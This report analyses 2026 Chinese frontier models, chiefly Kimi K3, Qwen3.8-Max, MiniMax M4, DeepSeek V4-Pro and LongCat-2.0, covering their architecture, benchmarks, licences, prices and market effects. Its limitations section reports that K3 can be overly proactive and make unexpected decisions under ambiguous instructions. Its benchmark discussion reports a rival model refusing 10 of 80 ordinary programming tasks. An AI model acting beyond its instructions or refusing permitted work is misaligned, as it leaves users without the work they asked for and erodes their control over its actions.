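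Kimi Delta Attention uses a table of fixed size, which can't retain every detail of a million tokens. K3 therefore uses it in only 69 of its 93 layers, with a compressed form of standard attention in the other 24. A million-token conversation needs about 29 gigabytes of working memory, compared with 112 if all 93 layers used the compressed standard form, based on the per-token figures in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the fixed-size tables take up more memory than they save.

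Attention Residuals change how layers pass on their results. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so by the 93rd layer any one layer's output is a small part of the sum. K3 divides its layers into seven blocks of twelve and one of nine. Each layer learns how much to draw from each earlier block and from the original input. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a model with this design matched an ordinary one with 20 per cent less training compute, according to DeepLearning.AI.

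### The 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency

Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. The figure compares the two models' scaling laws, fitted curves that predict validation loss (how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on) from training compute. K3's curve reaches the same loss as K2's with about 40% of the compute.

The gain covers everything Moonshot changed, including the architecture, the training data and the training methods. Attention Residuals' 20 per cent saving in compute is equivalent to a 1.25-fold gain, so if the improvements multiply, the other changes would account for a factor of 2. It is unclear how much of that comes from the larger number of experts. The measured gain also depends on the validation text, because a recipe looks more efficient if its training data resembles that text more closely.

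Moonshot used the efficiency gain to build a better model rather than to reduce training compute. If K3 was trained on the same number of tokens as K2, it used 3.2 times as much compute. At 2.5 times the efficiency, matching that training with K2's recipe would take about eight times K2's compute. The 2.5-fold figure applies only to training. On short texts, running K3 takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running K2.

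### Results against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Moonshot's launch post acknowledges that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The model card compares the three on several dozen tests, including these:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Source of K3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | Moonshot |
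| SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | Moonshot |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | Moonshot |
| FrontierSWE (difficult software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | Moonshot |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | Moonshot |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | Moonshot |
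| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | Artificial Analysis |

K3 is strongest at programming and searching the web. It beats Sol on seven of the nine programming tests on the card and Fable 5 on three. It is weaker on very hard academic questions, though it trails Sol by only one or two points on Humanity's Last Exam. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* overstates that gap when it describes K3 as well behind both American models on that exam and on CritPt.

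Moonshot's own scores need some caution because it usually ran K3's programming tests in Kimi Code, its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results), and took many of its rivals' scores from other sources. The harness seems to have made little difference where the card allows a comparison. On DeepSWE, another programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with the harness used for the public leaderboard. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Kimi Code.

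Safeguards had a larger effect. When Fable 5's safety system flags a request, a weaker model may answer instead. This "fallback" happened on 35 per cent of the SWE-Marathon tasks, so K3's seven-point lead on that test is partly due to Anthropic's safety policy. Moonshot had also adjusted the test's performance requirements to suit a different chip. On the in-house test, Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks, enough to account for much of its eight-point deficit.

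K3 ranked similarly in independent tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, gave it 57.1 points on its Intelligence Index, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for Sol. The next-best model with open weights, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. K3 also ranked first on a leaderboard where developers choose between two web pages without knowing which model made each. These results put K3 close behind the best public models of July 2026, though American companies have since released newer ones.

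### Post-training and the question of distillation

Moonshot finished K3 with distillation, using its own models as teachers. It trained nine versions with reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, programming, and work as an agent) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to combine their skills. That model wrote its own answers and received a reward for each token based on how likely the matching teacher was to write the same token.

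It is disputed whether K3 was also trained on a rival model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, tool use and programming. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy economist's study that also covers K3.

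K3's strengths match the areas Anthropic named, but the match is weak evidence because most labs were trying to improve at the same tasks. Taboga also argues that copied answers are a poor guide to long tasks. A model that imitates another learns from situations the other model got into, so after making its own mistake it may face a situation it has never seen. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Distillation alone is therefore less likely to have produced K3's results on long programming tasks, though Moonshot could have combined it with reinforcement learning.

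### Admitted limitations

Moonshot's launch post lists three weaknesses. K3 must receive its earlier reasoning at every turn of a conversation, and its answers can become very unstable if the software omits that reasoning or switches to K3 from another model partway through. K3 can also be too proactive. Moonshot trained it mainly on long, difficult tasks, and it may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, so the company advises developers to set explicit limits. Finally, K3 is noticeably less pleasant to use than Fable 5 or Sol, a difference that benchmark scores do not capture.

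The technical report also describes mixed results in computer security. K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, ArXivIQ reports, but had more difficulty turning flaws into working attacks. It failed in 75 per cent of the cases that required taking control of an operating system's kernel. It sometimes got stuck in unproductive debugging or submitted an attack without testing it properly.

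A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was in use by November. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested it on a task in which several teammates held different facts about where a jet could land. Kimi ruled out one landing zone using its own information, then accepted a colleague's suggestion of another without asking about the runway, which was flooded. It failed all six runs, but chose a different zone when it was given all the facts.

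### Licence, price and hardware

Anyone can download K3, but a company with more than 20 million dollars in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer the model as a cloud service. *Kimi's Tightrope*, an analysis on the blog Interconnected, notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above this limit. K2's licence was less restrictive. It added one condition to the permissive MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2".

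The licence thus lets Moonshot earn money from a model it has given away. In August it was seeking revenue-sharing deals with large American cloud companies, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*. The Chinese company Chinasoft International had already announced such an agreement in July. Because of the cost, analysts expected few customers to run K3 on their own computers.

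Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, connected by very fast links. The main reason is that tokens constantly move between chips to reach their experts, and the system works more efficiently when many chips can exchange them at high speed. Storing the weights alone would require fewer chips. Divided among 64, the 1.56 terabytes of weights take up only about 24 gigabytes on each chip, and the remaining memory can hold the working data of many conversations at once.

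Even Moonshot did not have enough chips at first. Within days of the launch, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its capacity. Its service speed has also varied. DeepLearning.AI listed 62 tokens per second at launch, while Taboga's comparison gives 32.9, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or Sol.

Through Moonshot's own service, K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Recently processed input costs $0.30 per million. Sol costs $5 for input and $30 for output, and Fable 5 costs $10 and $50. But K3 uses many tokens to reach an answer. It used about 130 million on Artificial Analysis's full set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Taboga reports that running the full set cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI found a smaller gap between K3 and Sol at launch,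 $0.95 per task against $1.04. By either measure K3 is much cheaper than Fable 5, but GLM-5.2 costs far less than all three, at $712 for the full set.

### The market reaction

Investors had reacted strongly to a Chinese model once before, in January 2025, when shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 per cent after the release of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that had reportedly cost very little to train. If good models needed so little computing power, companies might buy fewer chips. K3 gave investors less reason to expect that, because it was very large and priced close to American models.

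Taboga compared closing share prices on 15 and 17 July 2026, the days around K3's launch. Nvidia fell 4.6 per cent and the S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent. Other Chinese AI developers had the heaviest losses, with Zhipu down 35.1 per cent and MiniMax down 17.1 per cent. Alibaba lost only 0.7 per cent.

His explanation is that K3 added a competitor at the top of the market, which hurt companies that depend on selling models. Alibaba and other large technology groups have cloud services, customers and many other products to fall back on. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot, so it stood to gain from K3's success. The explanation fits the pattern but does not fully account for Zhipu's loss, because GLM-5.2 remained much cheaper to use than K3. However, Zhipu had just lost its place as developer of the best open-weight model.

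That week, companies were also reporting their earnings, investors were already revaluing chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga did not try to separate the effects of these events from K3's, so the figures show how far prices fell around the launch, not how much of the fall K3 caused.

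## Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and its stated aim of 10 trillion parameters

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, has said publicly that it expects to build models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters in later generations. Its flagship in the summer of 2026, Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. The weights are public, so outsiders can check the model's size, as they can with K3.

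### From preview to open weights

Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched K3, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported two days later that the team gave the size as 2.4 trillion parameters and promised the weights soon. Alibaba (2026) announced the finished model on 3 August, offering access through its cloud service that day and scheduling the weights for the following week. The weights came out on 12 August, according to Qwen's GitHub repository.

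Qwen3.8-Max is the first model in Alibaba's Max series that anyone can download. Alibaba had long published the weights of its smaller models but kept the Max models, its largest, on its own servers. Tencent Tech's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces this division back to 2024, when Qwen-Max-0428 was available only through Alibaba's chatbot and API.

The downloadable version does less than the one Alibaba sells. It accepts only text, while the paid service also takes images and video, and users cannot switch off the reasoning it writes before each answer. According to Qwen's model card, its native context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) is 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to 1,010,000. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* is therefore only partly right that the open version lacks the million-token window.

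Alibaba also wrote its own licence, which resembles Kimi K2's and has the same user and revenue limits above which a product must credit the model. A company that offers the model as a service, or sells an "AI work assistant" built on it, needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds 50 million dollars in any 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. K3's comparable rule for cloud services starts at 20 million dollars. Some medium-sized hosting companies can therefore offer Qwen3.8-Max without a separate licence but would have to negotiate one for K3, while the big cloud platforms exceed both limits. Alibaba attached no such conditions to Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with image input that it released two days later.

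### Size and architecture

Qwen's model card gives enough dimensions to check most of the parameter count. The model has 92 layers, each with 512 experts.

- One expert consists of three tables of 8,192 × 2,048 weights, or 50.3 million parameters.
- The experts of all 92 layers have 512 × 92 × 50.3 million = 2.37 trillion.
- The router picks 10 experts per layer for each token, so 10 × 92 × 50.3 million = 46 billion of these parameters are active.

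The rest of the calculation assumes that the one shared expert in each layer is the same size as the other experts and that the attention layers follow the usual layout for their type. Attention then accounts for about 40 billion parameters, the shared experts for 5 billion and the vocabulary for 4 billion. This gives a total of 2.42 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Both figures agree with Alibaba's.

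Qwen3.8-Max has about 13 per cent fewer total parameters than K3 and about 9 per cent fewer active ones. Its experts are fewer and larger than K3's, and they work at full width, unlike K3's chosen experts.

In other respects the two models are very similar. Qwen3.8-Max repeats a group of four layers 23 times. Three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet, a method with a fixed-size table like K3's, and the fourth uses standard attention. That makes 69 layers with a fixed-size table and 23 with standard attention, compared with 69 and 24 in K3. Tencent Tech describes K3's Kimi Delta Attention as a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, which fades all the rows of its table at one rate. Qwen3.8-Max keeps the ordinary running total between layers, which Moonshot replaced with Attention Residuals.

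The standard attention layers in Qwen3.8-Max increase the memory it needs for very long texts. Each of the 23 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, a single conversation of a million tokens takes up about 95 gigabytes. K3, which uses compressed attention, needs about 29 gigabytes. If all 92 of Qwen's layers used standard attention, it would need about 380 gigabytes.

### What Alibaba has published about training

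Alibaba built Qwen3.8-Max on the design of Qwen3.5, which it released in February 2026. The largest open model in that series has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and Qwen3.8-Max has about six times as many of each. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes the same combination of Gated DeltaNet and a mixture of experts. Alibaba trained both models on text and images together from the start of pre-training, whereas many earlier systems added vision to a finished language model.

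The company has said much less about the scale of the training. DeepLearning.AI lists the training data and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed, and the launch announcement and model card don't give the number of training tokens, the training compute or the number of chips. Alibaba was more open about an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, announced in September 2025 in a post titled "Just Scale it" (Qwen, 2025). That model had more than a trillion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). If Alibaba used the same number of tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, pre-training took 6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is only an illustration, since nothing shows that the amount of data stayed the same.

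More is known about the post-training. Alibaba concentrated on reinforcement learning for agents, and DeepLearning.AI summarises how it varied the tasks:

- Some consisted of a single job, and others contained several days' worth of work.
- The model worked with one file, several files or a hierarchy of folders.
- The harness changed too, with different tools, software versions and installed skills, so that the model would not become dependent on one of them.

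One reward system graded all the results by running the model's code, comparing text and images with written criteria, and using other agents to inspect the finished work. Alibaba also used the same mix of tasks and difficulty levels in every batch to keep training stable.

A chart in Alibaba's documentation shows the model's score rising from 0.474 to 0.725 during this stage. According to noze, the score peaks at about 4,000 training environments, each a simulated workplace with its own files, tools and tasks, and then declines. Alibaba evidently could not keep improving the model just by adding environments, though the curve alone does not show whether poorer environments, overtraining or something else caused the decline.

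### Price

Alibaba charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with recently processed input at $0.25. K3 costs $3, $15 and $0.30, but Qwen3.8-Max is more expensive per task because it generates so many tokens. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it cost $1.13 per task, against $0.86 for K3 and $0.54 for Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max. At those prices, Qwen3.8-Max must have used between 1.6 and 3.3 times as many tokens as K3, depending on the mix of input and output. The tests used one of the longer reasoning settings, and users can lower the cost by choosing one of the two shorter ones.

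### Reported results

Qwen3.8-Max scored higher than Qwen3.7-Max on all 31 tests listed on the model card, but the size of the gain varied greatly.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Who tested Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 21.6 | 56.6 | Alibaba |
| FrontierSWE (difficult software engineering) | 40.7 | 73.5 | Alibaba |
| PaperBench (reproducing research in code) | 64.8 | 93.0 | Alibaba |
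| Toolathlon Verified (work with many software tools) | 49.7 | 72.5 | Alibaba |
| QwenSWEBench (software engineering) | 63.4 | 80.7 | Alibaba, which also wrote the test |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 41.4 | 43.6 | Alibaba |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 65.3 | 66.3 | Alibaba |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 92.6 | Alibaba |
| Intelligence Index | 47 | 58 | Artificial Analysis |

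The large gains are in programming and agent tasks, where Alibaba concentrated its reinforcement learning. Scores on difficult academic questions barely changed, although GPQA Diamond scores had little room left to improve. It is therefore hard to tell from these results how much the larger model size helped, because Alibaba changed the post-training at the same time.

Alibaba's testing methods affect some of the scores. It wrote five of the 31 tests. On DeepSWE, it ran the model in two harnesses and reported the better result. It corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, and ran every model on the corrected version, which is fair to the models in its table but makes the scores hard to compare with those published elsewhere. On WideSearch, a test of gathering information online, Alibaba ran its own models in its own harness and competing models in Anthropic's Claude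 Code. Qwen3.8-Max led Claude Fable 5 there by only 0.7 points, a difference the harness could easily produce. According to noze, Alibaba compared its vision results with those of Qwen3.7-Plus, so the comparison does not measure improvement over the previous Max model.

Independent results support the claim of a large improvement. Artificial Analysis measured the 11-point rise on its Intelligence Index and placed the model fifth overall. K3 has 60 points on the same index, up from 57 at its launch in July, so scores from the two months can't be compared directly. Qwen3.8-Max also scored 51.3 per cent on Artificial Analysis's simulated banking requests, the best result of any model. On Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, it ranked fifth for text, second for vision and fourth for building web pages. TechNode reports that Qwen3.8-Max-0902,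 a version Alibaba trained further for programming and office work, later gained 22 points and took first place for web pages.

Alibaba says that in an internal test, the model worked on one software project for 16 days without human intervention. It produced oh-my-cli, a framework for building agents, which is on GitHub. Other programmers can judge the code, but they have only Alibaba's account of how the model produced it.

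### The first statement of 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Alibaba announced its larger models on 22 September 2026 at Apsara, its cloud division's annual conference in Hangzhou. Chief executive Eddie Wu said the company planned to train a model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). According to the press release, which LiveNews.co.nz reprinted as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), Qwen 4 was already in training, and two later series, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, were "projected to scale up to 5 to 10 trillion parameters".

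This appears to be the first time Alibaba gave the figure for a future Qwen model, though it had built an experimental 10-trillion-parameter model, M6-10T, in 2021. KrASIA's long account of the previous year's Apsara conference describes Wu's plans for "artificial superintelligence", AI that surpasses humans, but mentions no parameter target.

Wu stated a plan to train a very large model, and the press release forecasts its size, but neither is a commitment to 10 trillion parameters. The forecast range starts at 5 trillion, and the sentence in the press release that gives it includes no release date, active parameter count, context length or quantity of training data. It also doesn't give a separate size for each series. The natural reading is that Qwen 4.5 would have around 5 trillion parameters and Qwen 5 around 10 trillion, but both could fall anywhere in between.

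A subheading in the press release mentions Qwen 4 "in training" and a future 10-trillion-parameter model in the same line, so a hurried reader could conclude that Alibaba was already training a model of that size. The parameter range applies only to the generations after Qwen 4. Their version numbers are a poor guide to their release dates, because Alibaba went from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 in less than six months.

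### Data centres and spending

At the same conference, Wu said Alibaba Cloud aimed to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Wu justified the target by expected demand, estimating that "machine thinking" amounts to less than 3 per cent of all human thinking and could eventually reach a thousand times human capacity. Most of that growth would come from customers running models, so the target covers the whole cloud business, and training Qwen would use only part of the capacity.

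The money comes from a plan that Alibaba announced in February 2025, before the 10-trillion figure, to spend 380 billion yuan (about 53 billion dollars) on AI infrastructure over three years. That September, Alibaba (2025) said it would spend more than this, and Wu expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba has not tied a specific sum to a model of 5 or 10 trillion parameters.

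Alibaba also used the 2026 conference to show how AI might speed up its own research. Over about a month of automated runs, Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 cycles of designing training procedures, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. Alibaba said the updated model's "Artificial Analysis score" rose from 40 to 45. Those scores cannot be on the same scale as the 58 points from August. They may come from a revised index or from a single test within it.

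### What Alibaba has said since

Wu returned to the subject on 19 November, when Alibaba presented its quarterly results. The company was training its next-generation Qwen model on chips it had designed itself, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). The model is presumably Qwen 4. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, was to complete the launch of its Zhenwu M890 chip in 2026 and begin mass production of two successors, the V900 and J900, in 2027.

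Wu added that the pace of long-term model development would become "more controllable" as capacity grew in 2027 and 2028. This implies that a chip shortage was making the schedule hard to predict. If so, the models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters may have to wait for the new capacity, although Wu did not make that connection. Alibaba has growing income to pay for that capacity. Its revenue from AI products reached 17.92 billion yuan (about $2.67 billion) in the quarter, more than doubling year on year for the thirteenth quarter in a row.

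### Alibaba's plan and the ByteDance report

| | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Source | unnamed people who spoke to LatePost and the Financial Times | Eddie Wu and a company press release |
| Date | 6 and 7 August 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Size | more than 5 trillion; up to 10 trillion | 5 to 10 trillion |
| Stage | under discussion, or in early pre-training | planned for the generations after Qwen 4 |
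| Confirmed by the company | only that it wants a larger model | yes, as a plan |

Alibaba certainly made its statement, whereas the ByteDance report could be wrong in every detail. But if the Financial Times's sources were right, ByteDance was already using computing power on its model in August. Alibaba's statement is good evidence of what its managers intended in September, but it is not evidence that they had started. They can also easily reduce the model's size or drop the plan later, as companies often do with roadmaps.

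Alibaba had commercial reasons to name a large number. Apsara is a conference for cloud customers, who may prefer a supplier that seems likely to remain a leader, and the ByteDance reports had appeared less than seven weeks earlier. Alibaba's range has the same upper and lower limits as the figures in those two reports combined. Alibaba may have chosen its range in response, or both companies may have reached similar conclusions about what their chips will allow.

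Alibaba's record with Qwen3.8-Max is weak evidence that it will build a model up to four times as large. It announced the model's size in July and published weights of that size in August, roughly on schedule, but the model was nearly finished when Alibaba made the announcement. ByteDance could well be first to reach 5 trillion parameters, since Alibaba still has to finish Qwen 4.

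## MiniMax's planned 2.7-trillion-parameter model and the 1.6-trillion models of DeepSeek and Meituan

MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, released M4 on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. The press first reported on it in July, citing unnamed sources, as it did with ByteDance's model a month later. At that time the largest Chinese models were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each.

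### From M3 Pro to M4

The news site The Information first reported that MiniMax was building a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, citing two people familiar with the work. *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report on 8 July. MiniMax called the model M3 Pro internally, though the name might change. The company planned to publish the weights and could release the model as early as the third quarter. Reuters' *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model* gave the same size and date, citing a person with direct knowledge, and MiniMax declined to comment. Reuters' source may have been one of The Information's two sources.

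MiniMax confirmed the project on its half-year results call on 26 August. It expected M3 Pro to grow to about 3 trillion parameters, according to National Business Daily's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026), and planned more reinforcement learning and more training on long tasks.

The third quarter passed without a release. In October MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash, a much smaller model with 428 billion parameters (TechNode, *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model*, 2026). M4 came out about nine weeks after the quarter ended. It is almost certainly the model previously called M3 Pro, since its size matches the July reports.

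The unnamed people were right about the size of MiniMax's model but too optimistic about its release date. This is a modest reason to take similar reports about ByteDance seriously. But they spoke less than five months before the model's release and gave a definite size, whereas the Financial Times's sources gave only an upper limit for a ByteDance model in early pre-training.

MiniMax has not yet published M4's weights. It plans to do so after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Until then, the company is the only source for the figure of 2.74 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists the model as proprietary.

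M4 was also not China's largest model when it was released, because Moonshot had already launched the slightly larger Kimi K3 eight days after the July reports. MiniMax is already developing a successor, M4.1, and its head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, said on 5 December that the company had found a way to expand reinforcement learning further, according to IT Home's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

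### Why MiniMax built a larger model

MiniMax's previous flagship, M3, has 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, according to IT Home's *消息称稀宇科技MiniMax计划推出参数规模2.7万亿新一代大模型* (2026). M4 has 6.4 times as many total parameters and 2.9 times as many active ones.

MiniMax's launch post for M4 explains the increase in size by saying that larger models can solve more complex problems. On the August call, the company had said that M3 Pro would generalise better and have a higher ceiling. Founder and chief executive Yan Junjie told investors that language models were still at an early stage and had much room to improve. The company gave text models priority for computing power and used about four times as much to train them as to train its video models, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026).

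MiniMax also had commercial reasons for planning a larger model. M3 held its lead for only 12 days before Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook it, and critics blamed its small size, according to Huxiu's *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026). Huxiu puts M3 an order of magnitude behind its rivals in size, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro is less than four times as large. MiniMax's revenue rose 283 per cent to 117 million dollars in the first half of 2026, but its gross margin fell from 33.5 to 17.8 per cent. Huxiu attributes the fall to a price war and cheap subscriptions for business customers. A company that competes mainly on price can lose its customers as soon as a rival offers a better model at a similar price.

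MiniMax's falling share price is a less convincing explanation. Its market value dropped from 430 billion Hong Kong dollars in March to about 110 billion in late August, but the company was already building the larger model by early July, so the later part of the fall, including the 17 per cent lost around K3's launch, cannot have prompted the decision. The shares did rise by as much as 48 per cent on the day after M4's release, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

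M4's price suggests that MiniMax wants to remain a cheap supplier. It charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, roughly a quarter of K3's input price and a fifth of its output price. In China it charges 5 and 20 yuan, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax发布原生多模态模型M4*. M4 used about twice the median number of tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, but it still cost only $1.74 per task, less than half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the same overall score.

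### How MiniMax trained and runs M4 with limited chips

The low price depends partly on M4's small number of active parameters, which reduces the arithmetic per token. For long texts, memory is the bigger problem. The record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, is normally stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. MiniMax says HBM is relatively scarce in China and was a main constraint on its research.

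All 68 of M4's attention layers use sparse attention, which compares each new token with only some of the earlier ones. A small index first scores blocks of earlier text, and the layer then reads only the highest-scoring ones. MiniMax calls its version MSA2 and says it needs a quarter as much cache per token as the previous version and generates text eight times as fast.

A companion system, MFlashKV, moves most of the cache to solid-state drives, which hold far more data than HBM but are much slower. The index and the most frequently used blocks stay in fast memory. To avoid waiting for the drives, MFlashKV predicts which blocks the coming layers will need and loads them while the chip is working on the preceding layer.

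These changes let MiniMax make more use of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip subsidiary. MiniMax reports that M4 on the 950DT achieves three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, even though the Huawei chip has half the HBM and 13 per cent of the computing power. The comparison can't show how the two chips would perform on the same model, because it changes both the model and the chip, and the Kimi figures come from another company's tests. It does support the narrower claim that a lab can design a very large model around the weaknesses of the chips it can get.

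MiniMax has given fewer details about the scale of training. It used the equivalent of 20 per cent of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning, and it trained specialist models in 28 fields before merging them. Reinforcement learning and evaluation together use 30 to 40 per cent of the company's research computing, which is one reason it treats the cost of running a model as seriously as the cost of training it. A model has to generate huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, so faster generation also makes training cheaper.

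If M4 was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was, its pre-training took about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 66 billion × 33 trillion). Reinforcement learning would then have taken another 2.6 × 10²⁴, nearly as many as Kimi K2's entire pre-training. The token count is an assumption to illustrate the scale.

### DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes preview versions of two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion total parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek has published the weights of both. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a paper on software for mixtures of experts, dates the report to April 2026.

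V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.3 times as many active ones. The usual rule of 6 operations per active parameter per training token puts its pre-training at about 10²⁵ operations (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion). K3 has 1.2 trillion more parameters than V4-Pro, but it would have needed about the same amount of computation if Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as K2.

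Much of the report concerns long texts. V4-Pro alternates between two ways of shortening its cache, the record of earlier tokens. One merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then uses sparse attention to choose among the merged entries, while keeping a short stretch of recent text in full. The other merges many more tokens into each entry, leaving few enough entries for the model to compare a new token with all of them. At a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token and 10 per cent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters.

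DeepSeek also changed how layers pass on their results. Instead of the usual single running total, V4 carries several in parallel, and each layer mixes them using a small table of weights. In earlier versions of this idea, repeated mixing often made training numerically unstable in models with many layers. DeepSeek requires every entry in the table to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to 1:

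$$B_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j B_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_i B_{ij} = 1$$

Each new total then starts as a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot make it larger than the largest of them. Applying two such tables in sequence is the same as applying one table that also meets these conditions, so the limit holds however many layers the model has. To produce the table, the software makes all the entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

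In the first few layers, a fixed formula assigns tokens to experts in place of a learned router, so the same token always goes to the same experts. DeepSeek stores the routed experts' weights at 4 bits and, like Moonshot, exposed the model to the resulting rounding during training. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used them as teachers for a single model.

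### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for food delivery, announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026, when the weights were still "coming soon", according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026). The weights have since appeared on Hugging Face, where kernelpool's *LongCat 2.0 3bit UVMAX* is a version reduced to 3 bits per parameter.

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens. These figures again imply about 10²⁵ operations for pre-training. Meituan released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially without the revenue limits that Moonshot and Alibaba set for their largest models. The card gives no price for using the model through Meituan's own service.

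Meituan says it trained and deployed the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed for AI. It doesn't name the manufacturer, but describes the chips as an alternative platform. It also says the training run never had to return to an earlier saved state. If Meituan's account is accurate, a Chinese company has completed pre-training at about three times the scale of K2's without Nvidia's graphics processors.

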